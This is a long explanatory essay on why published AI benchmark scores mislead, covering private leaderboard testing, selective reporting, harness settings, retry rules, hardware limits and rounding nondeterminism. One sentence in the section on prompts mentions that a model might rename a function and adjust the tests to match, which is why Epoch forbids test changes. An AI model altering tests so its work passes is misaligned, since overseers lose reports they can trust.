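Private testing also gives vendors data. When Cohere went from one version on Chatbot Arena to three, its share of user requests rose from 5.9% to 19.4%. In another experiment, Singh and colleagues increased the share of Chatbot Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%. The model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from Chatbot Arena requests, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. LMArena replied that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed requests and uses an AI judge, so the result doesn't show how much a model would gain with real voters. The experiment supports the claim that a vendor can train for this style of test, but it is weaker evidence of how many leaderboard places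 the vendor would gain.

LMArena also rejected the charge of favouritism. It said that its testing policy had been public since March 2024, that any vendor could enter as many versions as the site had room for, and that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere in 2025. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that they began the study after one of Cohere's models seemed to be getting too few votes. Cohere competes with the companies they criticise, which is a reason for caution about the charge of favouritism but does not weaken the statistical argument.

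LMArena (2025) announced a rule change in May of that year. If a vendor had tested more than ten models in parallel before release, LMArena would mark the score as provisional until 2,000 new votes came in. The rule did not cover a vendor that tested exactly ten, although picking the best of ten is enough to add about one and a half standard errors to a score. If a score combined 3,000 votes from before the release with 2,000 from after it, three-fifths of the bias from luck would remain.

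Arena had dropped the threshold of ten by April 2026. Under its *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), the score of any model tested before release is preliminary until enough new votes come in. To have a score listed before the full release, a vendor must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release, and Arena removes the model if it differs. Vendors may still test several versions privately, including under a later version of the rules, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*. Arena's rules include neither of the stronger measures that Singh and colleagues had asked for, which were to publish every private score permanently and to set a public limit on private versions, for example three at a time.

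### Choosing benchmarks and rivals

A vendor can also choose which benchmarks to report. Suppose two support assistants are equally good and both vendors run the same 20 tests. By chance, each assistant will score higher on about ten of them. Each vendor can then publish accurate results for only the tests its assistant won.

*Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) records which benchmarks vendors put forward. Its dataset, Benchmarking-Cultures-25, covers 139 model releases in 2025 by 11 organisations, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Alibaba and DeepSeek. The researchers listed by hand every benchmark mentioned in the release announcements, 231 in all. Of these, 63.2% were each used by only one organisation, and 38.5% appeared in only one release. A few were widely used, such as GPQA Diamond and the mathematics exam AIME 2025.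 For most of the others, a buyer comparing two vendors would find a score from only one of them.

Baack and colleagues conclude that vendors use benchmarks in announcements more as flexible tools for telling a story of progress than as standard measurements. They also found that vendors describe the same benchmark as testing different abilities. The study's counts fit this conclusion, but they don't measure how often vendors hide bad results. An organisation may be the only one to use a benchmark because it sells an unusual product, or because the benchmark is new. The dataset leaves out technical documents such as model cards, where vendors may give more scores. It also can't include tests that a vendor ran and never mentioned, which matter most here.

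To compare its model with rivals on the chosen benchmarks, a vendor can run the rival models itself or copy scores that others have published. Of the 40 technical reports on open-weight models in *The novelty exposed*, eight reran all the rival models under one set-up, and 22 copied some or all of the rivals' scores. For nine of the other ten, the coding records neither practice.

Two AI models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, each coded every report in that study, and a third, Grok 4.7, settled their disagreements. A script checked that each quoted passage appeared in the report, but no human has checked whether the models interpreted those passages correctly. The first two models agreed fairly well, with a kappa of 0.77 on rerunning and 0.73 on copying. This agreement makes careless errors less likely, but all three models could have misread a report in the same way. The sample also excludes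 closed models, including most from OpenAI and Anthropic.

Copying a rival's published score doesn't always favour the vendor that does it, because the rival's own figure may be higher than an outsider's. For example, Anthropic reported 65% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet on GPQA Diamond, while Epoch AI reported 55%. Rerunning puts every model through the same test, but the vendor knows its own model's best settings and may not know its rival's. The larger risk is that a vendor chooses between copying and rerunning case by case. If a competitor of the support vendor advertises 80% and gets 74% when the vendor reruns it, the vendor could defend printing either number, but if it always prints the lower one, its chart will be biased. Buyers can check for this only if the vendor marks which scores it copied.

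### Changes of method between releases

Even comparisons between a vendor's own models can be unreliable, because the vendor may change its testing method from one model to the next. Anthropic tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 489 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified and gave it three tools, including one for planning. For Claude 4, it ran all 500 tasks, removed the planning tool and turned off reasoning, the step in which a model works through a problem in writing before it answers. It averaged five runs for Claude Opus 4.5. For Opus 4.6, it turned reasoning on and averaged 25 runs, and for Opus 4.7 it averaged five runs with reasoning at the maximum. The system card for Opus 4.6 puts several models' scores on this benchmark in one table, but only the Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 scores came from the same method.

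OpenAI was more consistent on this benchmark. From o3-mini onward it used 477 of the tasks and, where it gave details, averaged four runs. Google apparently used the full set for Gemini 3 and averaged ten runs. OpenAI changed its method more on AIME. For o1 it took the most common of 64 answers to each question, and for o3 the most common of eight. By GPT-5 it seems to have dropped this voting and let the model use tools, though it warned in a footnote against directly comparing results with and without tools.

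Averaging 25 runs instead of five makes a score more stable but doesn't raise it on average. Turning on reasoning or adding tools changes the system under test and will often raise the score, so part of a newer model's lead may come from the settings. Leaving out tasks can raise or lower a score. A model that solves 80% of 477 tasks would score between 76.3% and 80.9% on all 500, depending on how many of the missing 23 it can solve, and that range is wide enough to reverse many published leads.

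Haste before a launch could explain much of this variation in methods, even if nobody was looking for a better number. Staff may plan ten runs, find that a technical fault has spoiled three, and publish an average of five because everyone else is ready to release the model. Haste may still inflate the results, however, because hurried staff may recheck only the disappointing runs, as the support vendor's team did with its failed tickets.

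### Preregistration

Medical researchers limit this kind of selection by registering a trial before they enrol patients. They state what they will measure and how they will analyse it, so others can later check whether they kept to the plan. The support vendor could likewise publish a dated notice before the test, naming the exact version of the assistant, the number of tickets and runs, the marking rule and the competitors it will include. It would also promise to publish the result. It could keep the tickets private and publish a digital fingerprint of the file, a short code that would no longer match if anyone changed a ticket.

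A vendor that preregistered its evaluation couldn't quietly test ten versions and announce only the best, drop the tickets that went badly, or switch to a more flattering comparison. If a fault spoiled three runs, the vendor would have to say so and explain what it did instead. Preregistration wouldn't make the test tickets more like real customers' tickets or make the employee grade more strictly, because a vendor can also preregister a bad test.

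Preregistration is rare in AI evaluation partly because vendors can easily get around it. A drug trial takes months or years, so few companies could run one in secret before registering it. A vendor can run most benchmarks in hours, look at the score and then register the test. Registration is therefore much stronger evidence if someone else holds the tasks until the vendor has registered. Models also change until shortly before launch, and competitors could learn what is coming from a detailed registration. A vendor that registers alone also takes a commercial risk, because it may have to publish a mediocre score while its competitors still choose which scores to publish.

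Arena partly implements the idea. Once it starts testing a public model, the vendor can't stop the test, and Arena publishes the score when the test is complete. The rule doesn't cover the anonymous tests before release, where the selection happens.

Stating the number of tries would be much easier for a vendor than preregistering. Technical reports seldom give even the number of training runs. In *The novelty exposed*, only four of the 40 reported more than one run or gave a spread between runs. If the support vendor published "82%, the best of ten versions on the same 200 tickets", a buyer could subtract one to three percentage points for luck, depending on how similar the versions were.

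## The software and settings around the model

The support vendor could run a single test, publish the result whatever it was, and still mislead a buyer. Its 82% is the score of a model inside a particular harness (the software around the model), and the same model may score differently in another harness.

For each ticket, the invented vendor's harness sends the model the vendor's instructions, the customer's message and a description of its only tool, which searches the help pages. The model then outputs either a reply or a search request. The harness runs any requested search, adds the results to the conversation and sends everything back to the model. This continues until the model replies or reaches a limit. Suppose the test allowed ten searches per ticket, but the version on sale allows only three to save money. If 12 of the 164 right answers took more than three searches, and the assistant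 gets those tickets wrong under the lower limit, its score falls from 82% to 76%, or 152 out of 200.

Epoch AI's harness for SWE-bench Verified works in much the same way. The prompt describes the bug, lists the tools and forbids changes to the tests. In each turn the model takes one action, such as running a command or editing a file, then receives the output and a reminder of how many tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) it has left. A model that exceeds the limit must submit its work as it stands, though Epoch has seen this only in unusual cases, such as a model stuck in a loop. In February 2026, Epoch upgraded the harness, the test environments and the limits. When it retested key models, their scores rose significantly.

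On long tasks, the harness eventually has to delete or shorten part of the conversation history, because a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. Trimming also limits the total amount of text the model processes, which grows quickly because each turn normally sends the whole conversation again. If every turn adds 1,000 tokens, the model processes 100,000 tokens on turn 100 and about five million over all 100 turns. Doubling the number of turns roughly quadruples the total.

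### Two settings on ARC-AGI-3

In July 2026, OpenAI objected to what the ARC Prize Foundation's harness for ARC-AGI-3 was deleting. The foundation is a nonprofit that builds AI benchmarks, and ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games without instructions. According to the foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the model sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells each turn and chooses one action, such as pressing a key or clicking on a cell. The prompt tells the model only that it is playing a game, that the goal is to win, and that its whole reply will carry over to the next turn. The model gets no tools. ARC Prize's *Benchmarking Tooling (BETA)* adds that the harness retries when a structured reply is invalid. An attempt ends once the model has used five times as many actions as the human baseline for a level.

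The scoring penalizes wasted actions. If the human baseline for a level is h actions and the model finishes in a, it scores (h/a)², capped slightly above full marks. A model that needs twice as many actions as people gets 25% for the level, and one that needs five times as many gets 4%. Later levels count for more than early ones. A model that doesn't retain how a game works has to explore it again, and every extra action lowers its score.

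No leading model reached 1% on ARC-AGI-3 when the benchmark came out. GPT-5.6 Sol later scored 7.8%, which puzzled OpenAI because the same model had beaten the video game Pokémon FireRed. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributed much of the low score to the harness. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so Sol had access to its past moves and brief notes but not the plans behind them. It also deleted the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters.

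OpenAI reran the 25 public games through its own Responses API. It kept the model's reasoning from turn to turn and, instead of deleting old messages, turned on compaction, which summarises a conversation when it gets too long. Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, while using a sixth of the output tokens. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%. It reports only the combined effect of the two settings, so readers can't tell how much each contributed.

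François Chollet, ARC Prize's co-founder, largely accepted the result. As quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he ruled out harnesses built for the benchmark but approved of general settings that any customer can use. He said that using different settings for different vendors creates "a potential parity issue", but that this is tolerable if testers clearly report the settings and the cost.

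The comparison in that headline is weaker than it looks because Sol's 38.3% came from the public games, whereas the 30.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 is a verified score, which ARC Prize measures on semi-private games. In the same harness, Sol had scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) also notes that a short testing window limited testing of Opus 5 to one level of reasoning effort, the setting for how much a model reasons before it acts.

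### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, ARC Prize tested it on the semi-private games in two harnesses. The Standard harness keeps only any notes the model writes in its replies. The Provider Adapter harness uses the vendor's features, which for OpenAI are retained reasoning and compaction. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the score and cost at every effort level.

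| Reasoning effort | Standard: score | Provider Adapter: score | Standard: cost | Provider Adapter: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,098 | $17,332 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,317 | $18,147 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,090 | $19,285 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,166 | $21,298 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,791 | $23,457 |

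The scores that news reports usually compare, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from different effort levels, max and high respectively. The harness made a difference of 35.9 points at max effort, 45.1 at high and 80.5 at low. With reasoning turned off, Astra in the Provider Adapter still beat its best Standard score by 34 points. At that setting there should be little private reasoning to keep, so the handling of long histories may explain most of that gain.

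The higher-scoring Provider Adapter runs also cost less at every effort level. ARC Prize reports that they were about 3.7 times as fast overall and used 49% fewer tokens when both harnesses solved the same game at the same effort level.

Small differences within the Provider Adapter column mean very little. ARC Prize's testing policy is to use a single run. The semi-private set has 55 games, so the 1.3-point difference between max and high effort is less than one game's share of the total score.

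OpenAI's launch table put Astra's 99.9% beside 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. According to a footnote, Astra used OpenAI's harness and Sol used the Standard one. The 92-point gap therefore reflects both a better model and a better harness, and OpenAI had shown five weeks earlier how badly the Standard harness suited Sol. With the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% and Sol 7.8%, which is still a large improvement. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* makes this correction and admits that TNW's own launch coverage had repeated the faulty comparison.

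The mistake is easy to repeat because ARC Prize's *Results* lists 99.95% for GPT-6 and 7.78% for GPT-5.6 in a single column. By November 2026, that column also included 100% for GPT-6.2, 99.1% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 97.7% for Claude Fable 5.2, so the benchmark is no longer much help in determining which leading model is best.

### Figures that changed after the launch

OpenAI published its launch post for Astra shortly after 2 p.m. on 3 September, withdrew it, and then republished it with different benchmark figures. The company said it withdrew the post for reasons unrelated to the figures. In *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, Forlini (2026) compared archived copies of the page. Several figures have since changed again.

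| Result | First version | Republished version | Later version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra, hallucination rate (lower is better) | 4.2% | 2% | 4.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, hallucination rate | 12.2% | 9.4% | 12.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's own version of ExploitBench | 5.5% | 11.5% | 5.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, FrontierMath Tier 4 | 83% | 80.5% | 83% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, FrontierMath Tier 4 | 87.8% | 78% | 87.8% |
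| Claude Fable 5.1, HealthBench Professional | 56.6% | 58.1% | 58.1% |
| Claude Opus 5, HealthBench Professional | 54.5% | 56.4% | 56.4% |

Astra's coding score also rose, from 57.7% to 57.9%. The largest lasting changes favoured Anthropic. The figures that most favoured Astra over Anthropic's models, those for FrontierMath, were temporary, but they were on the page when most readers could first open it. Fable's FrontierMath score was 83% the next day and later returned to 87.8%. All these FrontierMath scores match whole numbers of Tier 4's 41 private problems, so the number Fable solved apparently went from 36 to 32, then 34, then back to 36.

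OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations have noise of a few percentage points, depending on the exact version of the model, the harness and the run. This is true, but a few points matter a great deal when a rate is low. The hallucination figure moved by 2.2 points, which halved it. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, two Stanford researchers whom Forlini interviewed, pointed out that OpenAI's system card doesn't give the number of test items for that benchmark. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at Snorkel AI, was not surprised by late changes, since versions and settings often shift in the last days before a launch. Chen would like companies to say what changed whenever they revise a score.

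In two cases, other documents suggest what happened. A draft that OpenAI sent to journalists gave Astra 98.6% on ARC-AGI-3, which matches ARC Prize's result at max effort. The published figure matches the result at high effort. OpenAI probably just switched to the best row of the table, since its page notes that scores are the maximum at any effort.

OpenAI has given two explanations of the ExploitBench change. It told Forlini that Sol's 11.5% came from a reasoning level that customers cannot buy, which would make that score too high for the product on sale. It now says on its launch page that the 5.5% is an artifact of a 300-turn limit that customers using max effort would not face, which would make that score too low. The test has only 20 software vulnerabilities, so the two scores differ by little more than one vulnerability on average.

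### A common harness or the vendor's own

ARC Prize prefers a common harness because a harness can contain its designer's solution to the test. The foundation hired researchers to build harnesses around three public games, then tested the harnesses on the other public games, which the researchers had not seen. With one of the harnesses, Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game and stayed at 0% on another. The 97.1% mostly reflects what the researchers knew. ARC Prize has also released a harness that gets 100% on all the public games by replaying human moves, so it matters which games an outside toolkit's results cover. TNW reports that a harness from Nvidia took Claude Opus 5 from 30.2% to clearing every level, and Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* claims nearly the same result for a general-purpose toolkit.

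A common harness also gives every vendor's model the same information in the same form. If one model then scores higher than another, the difference can't come from better software around it.

OpenAI replies that it trained its models to keep their private reasoning and runs them that way in ChatGPT and its coding agent, Codex. A harness that discards that reasoning tests the model under conditions few customers will encounter. OpenAI's two settings contain nothing about ARC-AGI-3 and any developer can turn them on, so ARC Prize's evidence about hand-built harnesses doesn't count against them.

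The Standard harness also biases results, because it favors models that write good notes in their visible replies. Astra developed a compact shorthand for these notes, with entries such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2". A model that reasons just as well but leaves its plans in private reasoning would score lower. ARC Prize says it tries to give people and AI systems the same test, but its human testers could remember what they had been thinking a move earlier. The Provider Adapter is closer to the human conditions in that respect.

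A vendor can keep adjusting its own harness until the score improves. The harness also isn't always the same as the product on sale. OpenAI states on its launch page that it ran its models in a research environment or through its API, and that ChatGPT may give slightly different output. The highest score across all effort settings also doesn't show what a customer would get by always using medium effort.

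Which harness is better depends on what the reader wants to know. A researcher asking how much OpenAI's models improved from Sol to Astra when given as little help as possible should compare 7.8% with 62.7%. A developer who will call Astra with OpenAI's recommended settings learns more from the 99.9%. A company that plans to build the model into its own software can't rely on either number and has to test the model there. Someone worried about misuse should look at the strongest harness anyone has built, because others could build it too. For coding tests, Epoch AI similarly recommends using a standard harness to compare models and leading products such as Claude Code to find the limit of what is possible.

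The hypothetical vendor sells a finished assistant, so its own harness is the right one for testing its claim, provided that customers get the same search limit and instructions. If a competitor's assistant scores 78% on the same tickets in the competitor's harness, a support manager can compare the two products fairly. The scores are weak evidence of which company has the better model, but the manager doesn't need to know that to choose a product.

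### How large the effects are elsewhere

Epoch found that changing only the harness shifted SWE-bench Verified scores by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese open-weight model. The best reported score rose six points in the six months before OpenAI abandoned the benchmark. If Epoch's figures are percentage points, even the smaller one is nearly twice that gain.

An earlier review of the benchmark, *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025), put the effect of the harness as high as 20%. It cites Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which rose from 62.3% to 70.2% with a custom harness, and GPT-4o, which rose from 23% to 33.2% when the harness changed from SWE-Agent to Agentless. DeepSeek reported 57.6% for its R1-0528 model with Agentless, whereas the reviewers measured 33% with their own tools. The gap of almost 25 points may have several causes, but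 the reviewers often saw models fail tasks because they couldn't operate the tools they had. Vendors train their models with particular tools, and some of the skill does not carry over to other tools.

The programming interface can matter as much as the tools. MiniMax (2025), which makes the M2 model, found that many customers were using an interface that could not pass the model's earlier reasoning back to it. The company tested M2 with and without that reasoning.

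| Benchmark | Earlier reasoning kept | Earlier reasoning dropped | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| tau²-bench | 87 | 64 | 23 |
| BrowseComp | 44.0 | 31.4 | 12.6 |
| GAIA | 75.7 | 67.9 | 7.8 |
| xBench | 72.0 | 66.0 | 6.0 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 69.4 | 67.2 | 2.2 |

MiniMax used these figures to recommend its own interface, so it had an interest in showing a large effect. But OpenAI found the same cause on ARC-AGI-3, and it reports a similarly small gain on SWE-bench Verified, up to 3%, from its Responses API. Coding scores may drop less because the edited files preserve much of a model's progress even when the harness drops its reasoning. Tau²-bench, in which the model helps a simulated user over a conversation, is much closer to the support assistant's work. An outside tester who connected the assistant's model through the wrong interface could easily report a score far below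 82% and blame the model. Epoch found that the choice of hosting provider can also change scores.

By contrast, the wording of the prompt now seems to matter little on simple question-and-answer tests. On GPQA Diamond, popular testing programs use different instructions and set the temperature anywhere from 0 to 1. Epoch tried several combinations with gpt-oss, an open-weight OpenAI model, and got average scores from 74% to 80%. With only 198 questions, the differences were not statistically significant, and scores varied about as much when Epoch repeated a test without changing anything. These tests could still have missed a real effect of a few points. Epoch also says vendors' scores on this benchmark match those of outside testers, despite exceptions such as the ten-point gap for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

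Prompts can affect results more when a model works through many steps. Epoch forbids changes to the tests because a model might otherwise rename a function, adjust the tests to match, and then fail the original tests that decide its score. For the coding benchmark FrontierCode, OpenAI used an extra message to ask Astra for "clean, mergeable code" and warn it against unnecessary test files. OpenAI says the message resembles one in Codex and that it did not optimise the wording for the benchmark. Even with the message, Astra scored 53.3% on the main set, just behind Claude Fable 5 at 53.5%.

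### Counting attempts

A harness can also let a model try a task more than once, and the rule for combining the tries can change the score more than any tool. Let p be the chance that one try is right, and suppose that the tries are independent. All k tries fail with probability (1 − p)^k, which gives

at least one of k tries right = 1 − (1 − p)^k

all k tries right = p^k

Under a majority vote, the harness submits the most common answer. With three tries, the vote is certain to be right if all three are right, or if exactly two are, which can happen in three ways. If each try has a chance p of being right and the wrong answers all agree, the chance of a correct result is p³ + 3p²(1 − p). The chance is somewhat higher if wrong answers differ, because a single right answer can then tie for the most votes.

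If the assistant had an 82% chance of getting each ticket right, the vendor could report 99.4% for "right at least once in three tries", 91% for a majority vote or 55% for "right every time", all from the same assistant. But tickets differ in difficulty. In an earlier example, the assistant always gets 140 tickets right, always gets 12 wrong and gets each of the other 48 right half the time. In three tries at each of those 48, it gets 42 right at least once and six right all three times.

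| Rule | Every ticket has an 82% chance | 140 always right, 48 half the time, 12 never | 164 always right, 36 never |
|---|---|---|---|
| One try | 82% | 82% | 82% |
| At least one of three right | 99.4% | 91% | 82% |
| Majority of three right | 91% | 82% | 82% |
| All three right | 55% | 73% | 82% |

The more the tickets vary in difficulty, the closer the score for succeeding at least once is to the score for succeeding every time. Extra tries don't help with tickets the assistant always gets wrong, and repetition doesn't lower the score on tickets it always gets right. Formulas that assume identical tickets therefore overstate both the benefit of extra tries and the difficulty of being right every time.

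OpenAI's results on SRE-Bench, which tests whether a model can work out what a program does without seeing its source code, show how much a model's chance of success can vary between tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 55.9% of the tasks in one attempt. If its chance of success had been the same on every task, it would have solved 96% within four attempts. It solved 68.7%, failing almost a third of the tasks all four times. Astra's score rose from 88.0% with one attempt to 99.2% with four, so most of its failures were on tasks it could solve on another try.

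An "at least one right" score is useful only if something can recognise the right answer. A programmer may have tests that reject bad fixes, and some coding harnesses write several fixes and choose one to submit. These harnesses usually score between the single-try score and the at-least-one score, depending on how well they choose, and the extra tries cost money. Brand and Denain recommend watching the single-try score, since it is closer to what people get from tools such as Claude Code. The single-try score is also the one to watch for the support assistant, unless the vendor sells a reliable way to check its replies, because a customer who receives three different answers about a refund won't know which one to believe.

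## Hardware, computing resources and model hosting

Two testers can run the same model on the same tasks in the same harness and still get different scores because their machines differ. One machine may run out of memory during a task or round numbers differently. A hosting provider, which runs the model for others, may also misconfigure it. The support vendor ran its 200 tickets on its own servers, so a buyer using other machines may not get 82%.

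### Memory limits

Anthropic learned how much memory matters when its scores on the coding benchmark Terminal-Bench 2.0 didn't match the official leaderboard. In this benchmark, a model works inside a container, an isolated virtual computer where it writes programs, installs software and runs tests. The benchmark recommends an amount of memory and processing power for each task. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports that as many as 6% of tasks were failing because of container errors, mostly for reasons unrelated to the model's ability.

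Container software uses one number for the resources it guarantees and another for the limit at which it shuts the container down. The problem was that Anthropic had set both to the recommended amount, so a brief spike in memory use could end the attempt. The service behind the official leaderboard lets containers exceed their allocation temporarily.

Anthropic then ran the benchmark in six configurations, from a strictly enforced limit to no limit, with the same Claude model, harness and tasks each time. It gives figures for three of the configurations.

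| Resource limit | Infrastructure errors | Success rate compared with strict enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended amount, strictly enforced | 5.8% | – |
| Three times the recommended amount | 2.1% | No significant change |
| No limit | 0.5% | 6 points higher |

Increasing memory to three times the recommended amount reduced errors by 3.7 percentage points but hardly changed the success rate, because the model would have failed most of the crashed tasks anyway. Adding more memory beyond that reduced errors by only another 1.6 points but raised the success rate by almost four. Even if the model had solved every task that no longer crashed, more than two points of that rise would be unexplained. Anthropic attributes the rise to approaches that only work with plenty of memory, such as installing large software packages or running heavy tests.

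One task asks for a Bayesian network, a statistical model of how several variables depend on each other. Some AI models begin by installing the usual data-science packages, and under a tight memory limit the container runs out of memory during the installation, before the model has written any of its solution. Other AI models program the mathematics from scratch and need very little memory. The memory limit therefore determines which approach succeeds, and whether the task tests economical programming or programming with ample resources. Results are more useful to a buyer when the limit is close to the memory available on its own machines.

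The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where tasks need less memory. Anthropic ran 227 of its problems ten times each, and scores were 1.54 points higher with five times the baseline memory. Anthropic has not rigorously tested other companies' models. For Terminal-Bench, it suggests guaranteeing each container the recommended amount and shutting it down only if it reaches three times that amount. It also advises readers to distrust leads of less than three points until they know the configurations match. This advice casts doubt on many of Anthropic's own published leads, so self-interest probably doesn't explain it.

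### Time limits

Slow machines can also lower a score if the harness has a time limit. Suppose the support vendor's harness marks any reply that takes over 30 seconds as wrong. On the vendor's machines every reply arrives in time. On a buyer's slower machines, 12% of the otherwise correct replies arrive late:

score = accuracy × (1 − share of correct replies that are late) = 0.82 × 0.88 = 0.72

About 20 of the 164 correct replies miss the time limit, leaving 144 and lowering the score from 82% to 72%, though the assistant's ability is unchanged. If the slower machines delayed 12% of all replies, rather than 12% of the correct ones, the loss would probably be smaller, because hard tickets tend to take longest and the assistant gets more of them wrong. Removing the time limit would restore the 82% score, but the buyer's customers would still have to wait.

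Anthropic's staff have noticed that success rates vary with the time of day, probably because the model responds more slowly when many people are using it, but they have not measured this. A vendor can avoid the problem by reserving machines for its tests, but outside testers usually have to share the public service. An outsider's score may therefore be lower than the vendor's even if both test honestly. Anthropic recommends running public coding tests at several times and on several days.

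### Rounding and the order of addition

Machines also affect scores through arithmetic. Computers usually store numbers in floating-point form, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by an AI company in September 2025, illustrates this with three digits. The sum of 1,230 and 23.4 is 1,253.4, but the computer has to store it as 1,250. Because of this rounding, the order of addition can change the result:

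(0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ = 0

0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) = 0.1

In the first line, 10²⁰ is so large that 0.1 falls beyond the last digit the computer keeps. The sum is stored as 10²⁰, and subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0. In the second line, the large numbers cancel before the computer adds 0.1.

A language model does an enormous number of additions for every token it writes. Their order depends on the type of chip, the number of chips sharing the work, and the batch size, which is the number of requests processed together. The size of the rounding error depends on the number format. Most models calculate in 16-bit formats, often BF16, which keeps only two or three significant digits, whereas 32-bit numbers keep about seven.

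These errors matter when two tokens are almost equally likely. Yuan, Li and colleagues give an example in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (2025). In one run, a model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In another run of the same question, "have" was slightly more likely, at 46.65% against 46.64% for "know". At temperature zero a model always picks the most likely token, so the two answers continued with different words. Each later token depends on the earlier ones, so the answers can diverge further.

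If rounding changes each token with probability q, an answer of L tokens stays the same with probability (1 − q)^L. When q is 1 in 1,000, a 100-token answer stays the same 90% of the time, but a 3,000-token answer does so only 5% of the time. Rounding therefore most affects models that reason at length before answering.

According to Thinking Machines Lab, the order changes mainly because the batch size varies with how many other customers are sending requests at that moment. The company disputes the common explanation that thousands of parallel calculations finish in an unpredictable sequence. It repeated one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a graphics chip and got exactly the same result each time.

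A company asked a large Qwen model 1,000 times at temperature zero to describe the physicist Richard Feynman, and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses had the same first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". Both are correct, so a difference in wording does not always change the score. When the company made the order of addition the same for every batch size, all 1,000 responses were identical.

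### How far rounding moves a score

Yuan and colleagues measured the effect on scores by running four models of seven or eight billion parameters at temperature zero in 12 configurations. The configurations combined two types of Nvidia chip, two or four chips, and three batch sizes. The table gives the standard deviation of each model's 12 scores, in percentage points, on two sets of mathematics problems.

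| Model | AIME 2024 (30 problems), BF16 | AIME 2024, 32-bit | MATH500 (500 problems), BF16 | MATH500, 32-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 9.15 | 0 | 1.04 | 0.12 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 4.60 | 0 | 1.59 | 0.23 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 | 0 | 0.83 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92 | 0 | 0.94 | 0.13 |

The study's summary describes the largest standard deviation, 9.15 points, as "up to 9% variation in accuracy", which makes it sound like the gap between the best and worst configurations. That gap must have been at least 17.5 points, because 12 scores with a given gap have the highest standard deviation when half of them lie at each end. Each AIME problem is worth 3.3 points, so the best configuration solved at least six more problems than the worst.

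Most of this instability comes from judging a model by one attempt at 30 problems. On the 500-problem test, the same model's scores had a standard deviation of about one point. Yuan and colleagues also tried the usual remedy of generating answers with some randomness and averaging many runs. With 64 runs per configuration, the standard deviation on AIME fell to 0.37 points in BF16 and was 0.74 points with 32-bit numbers, so the extra precision brought no visible benefit there.

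Later work confirms that the texts differ, but provides less evidence about scores. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, ran three small models on four benchmarks and three types of Nvidia chip. Depending on the model and benchmark, the output text differed between at least two of the chips for 31% to 100% of the problems. Using 16-bit storage and 32-bit calculation, a method that Yuan and colleagues had proposed, reduced this share to 0.51% or less. Also fixing the order of addition reduced it to zero in 11 of 12 cases. In the twelfth, one token changed in one problem, but the final answer stayed the same.

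In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) examined how token probabilities changed when they ran the same questions in batches with different other questions, on Nvidia and Huawei chips. The probabilities shifted by similar amounts in all four models they tested. The shifts were much larger for tokens with a probability between 0.1 and 0.9 than for tokens with a probability near 0 or 1.

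Some apparent hardware effects have other causes. Cooper and colleagues found that the standard prompt format for Llama 3.2 inserts the current date. When their tests ran over two calendar days, up to 37.6% of problems seemed to diverge between chips only because the prompts had different dates. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that storing a model's working memory of a conversation in a less precise format at first seemed to affect accuracy, but the difference shrank to within ordinary variation on repetition.

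Vendors could keep the order of addition constant, but this slows the service down. In Thinking Machines Lab's test, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds normally and 42 seconds with an improved version of the constant-order method. *LLM-42* (2026) reports that a single request for reproducible output reduced a server's total output by 56%, because every request in the batch had to use the slower calculations. It proposes calculating quickly and then checking the result. *CoRun* (2026) instead keeps most of the fast calculations and pads the batches to a constant shape. SGLang, a widely used program for running models, now has a reproducible mode, according to LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025), but few commercial services run that way.

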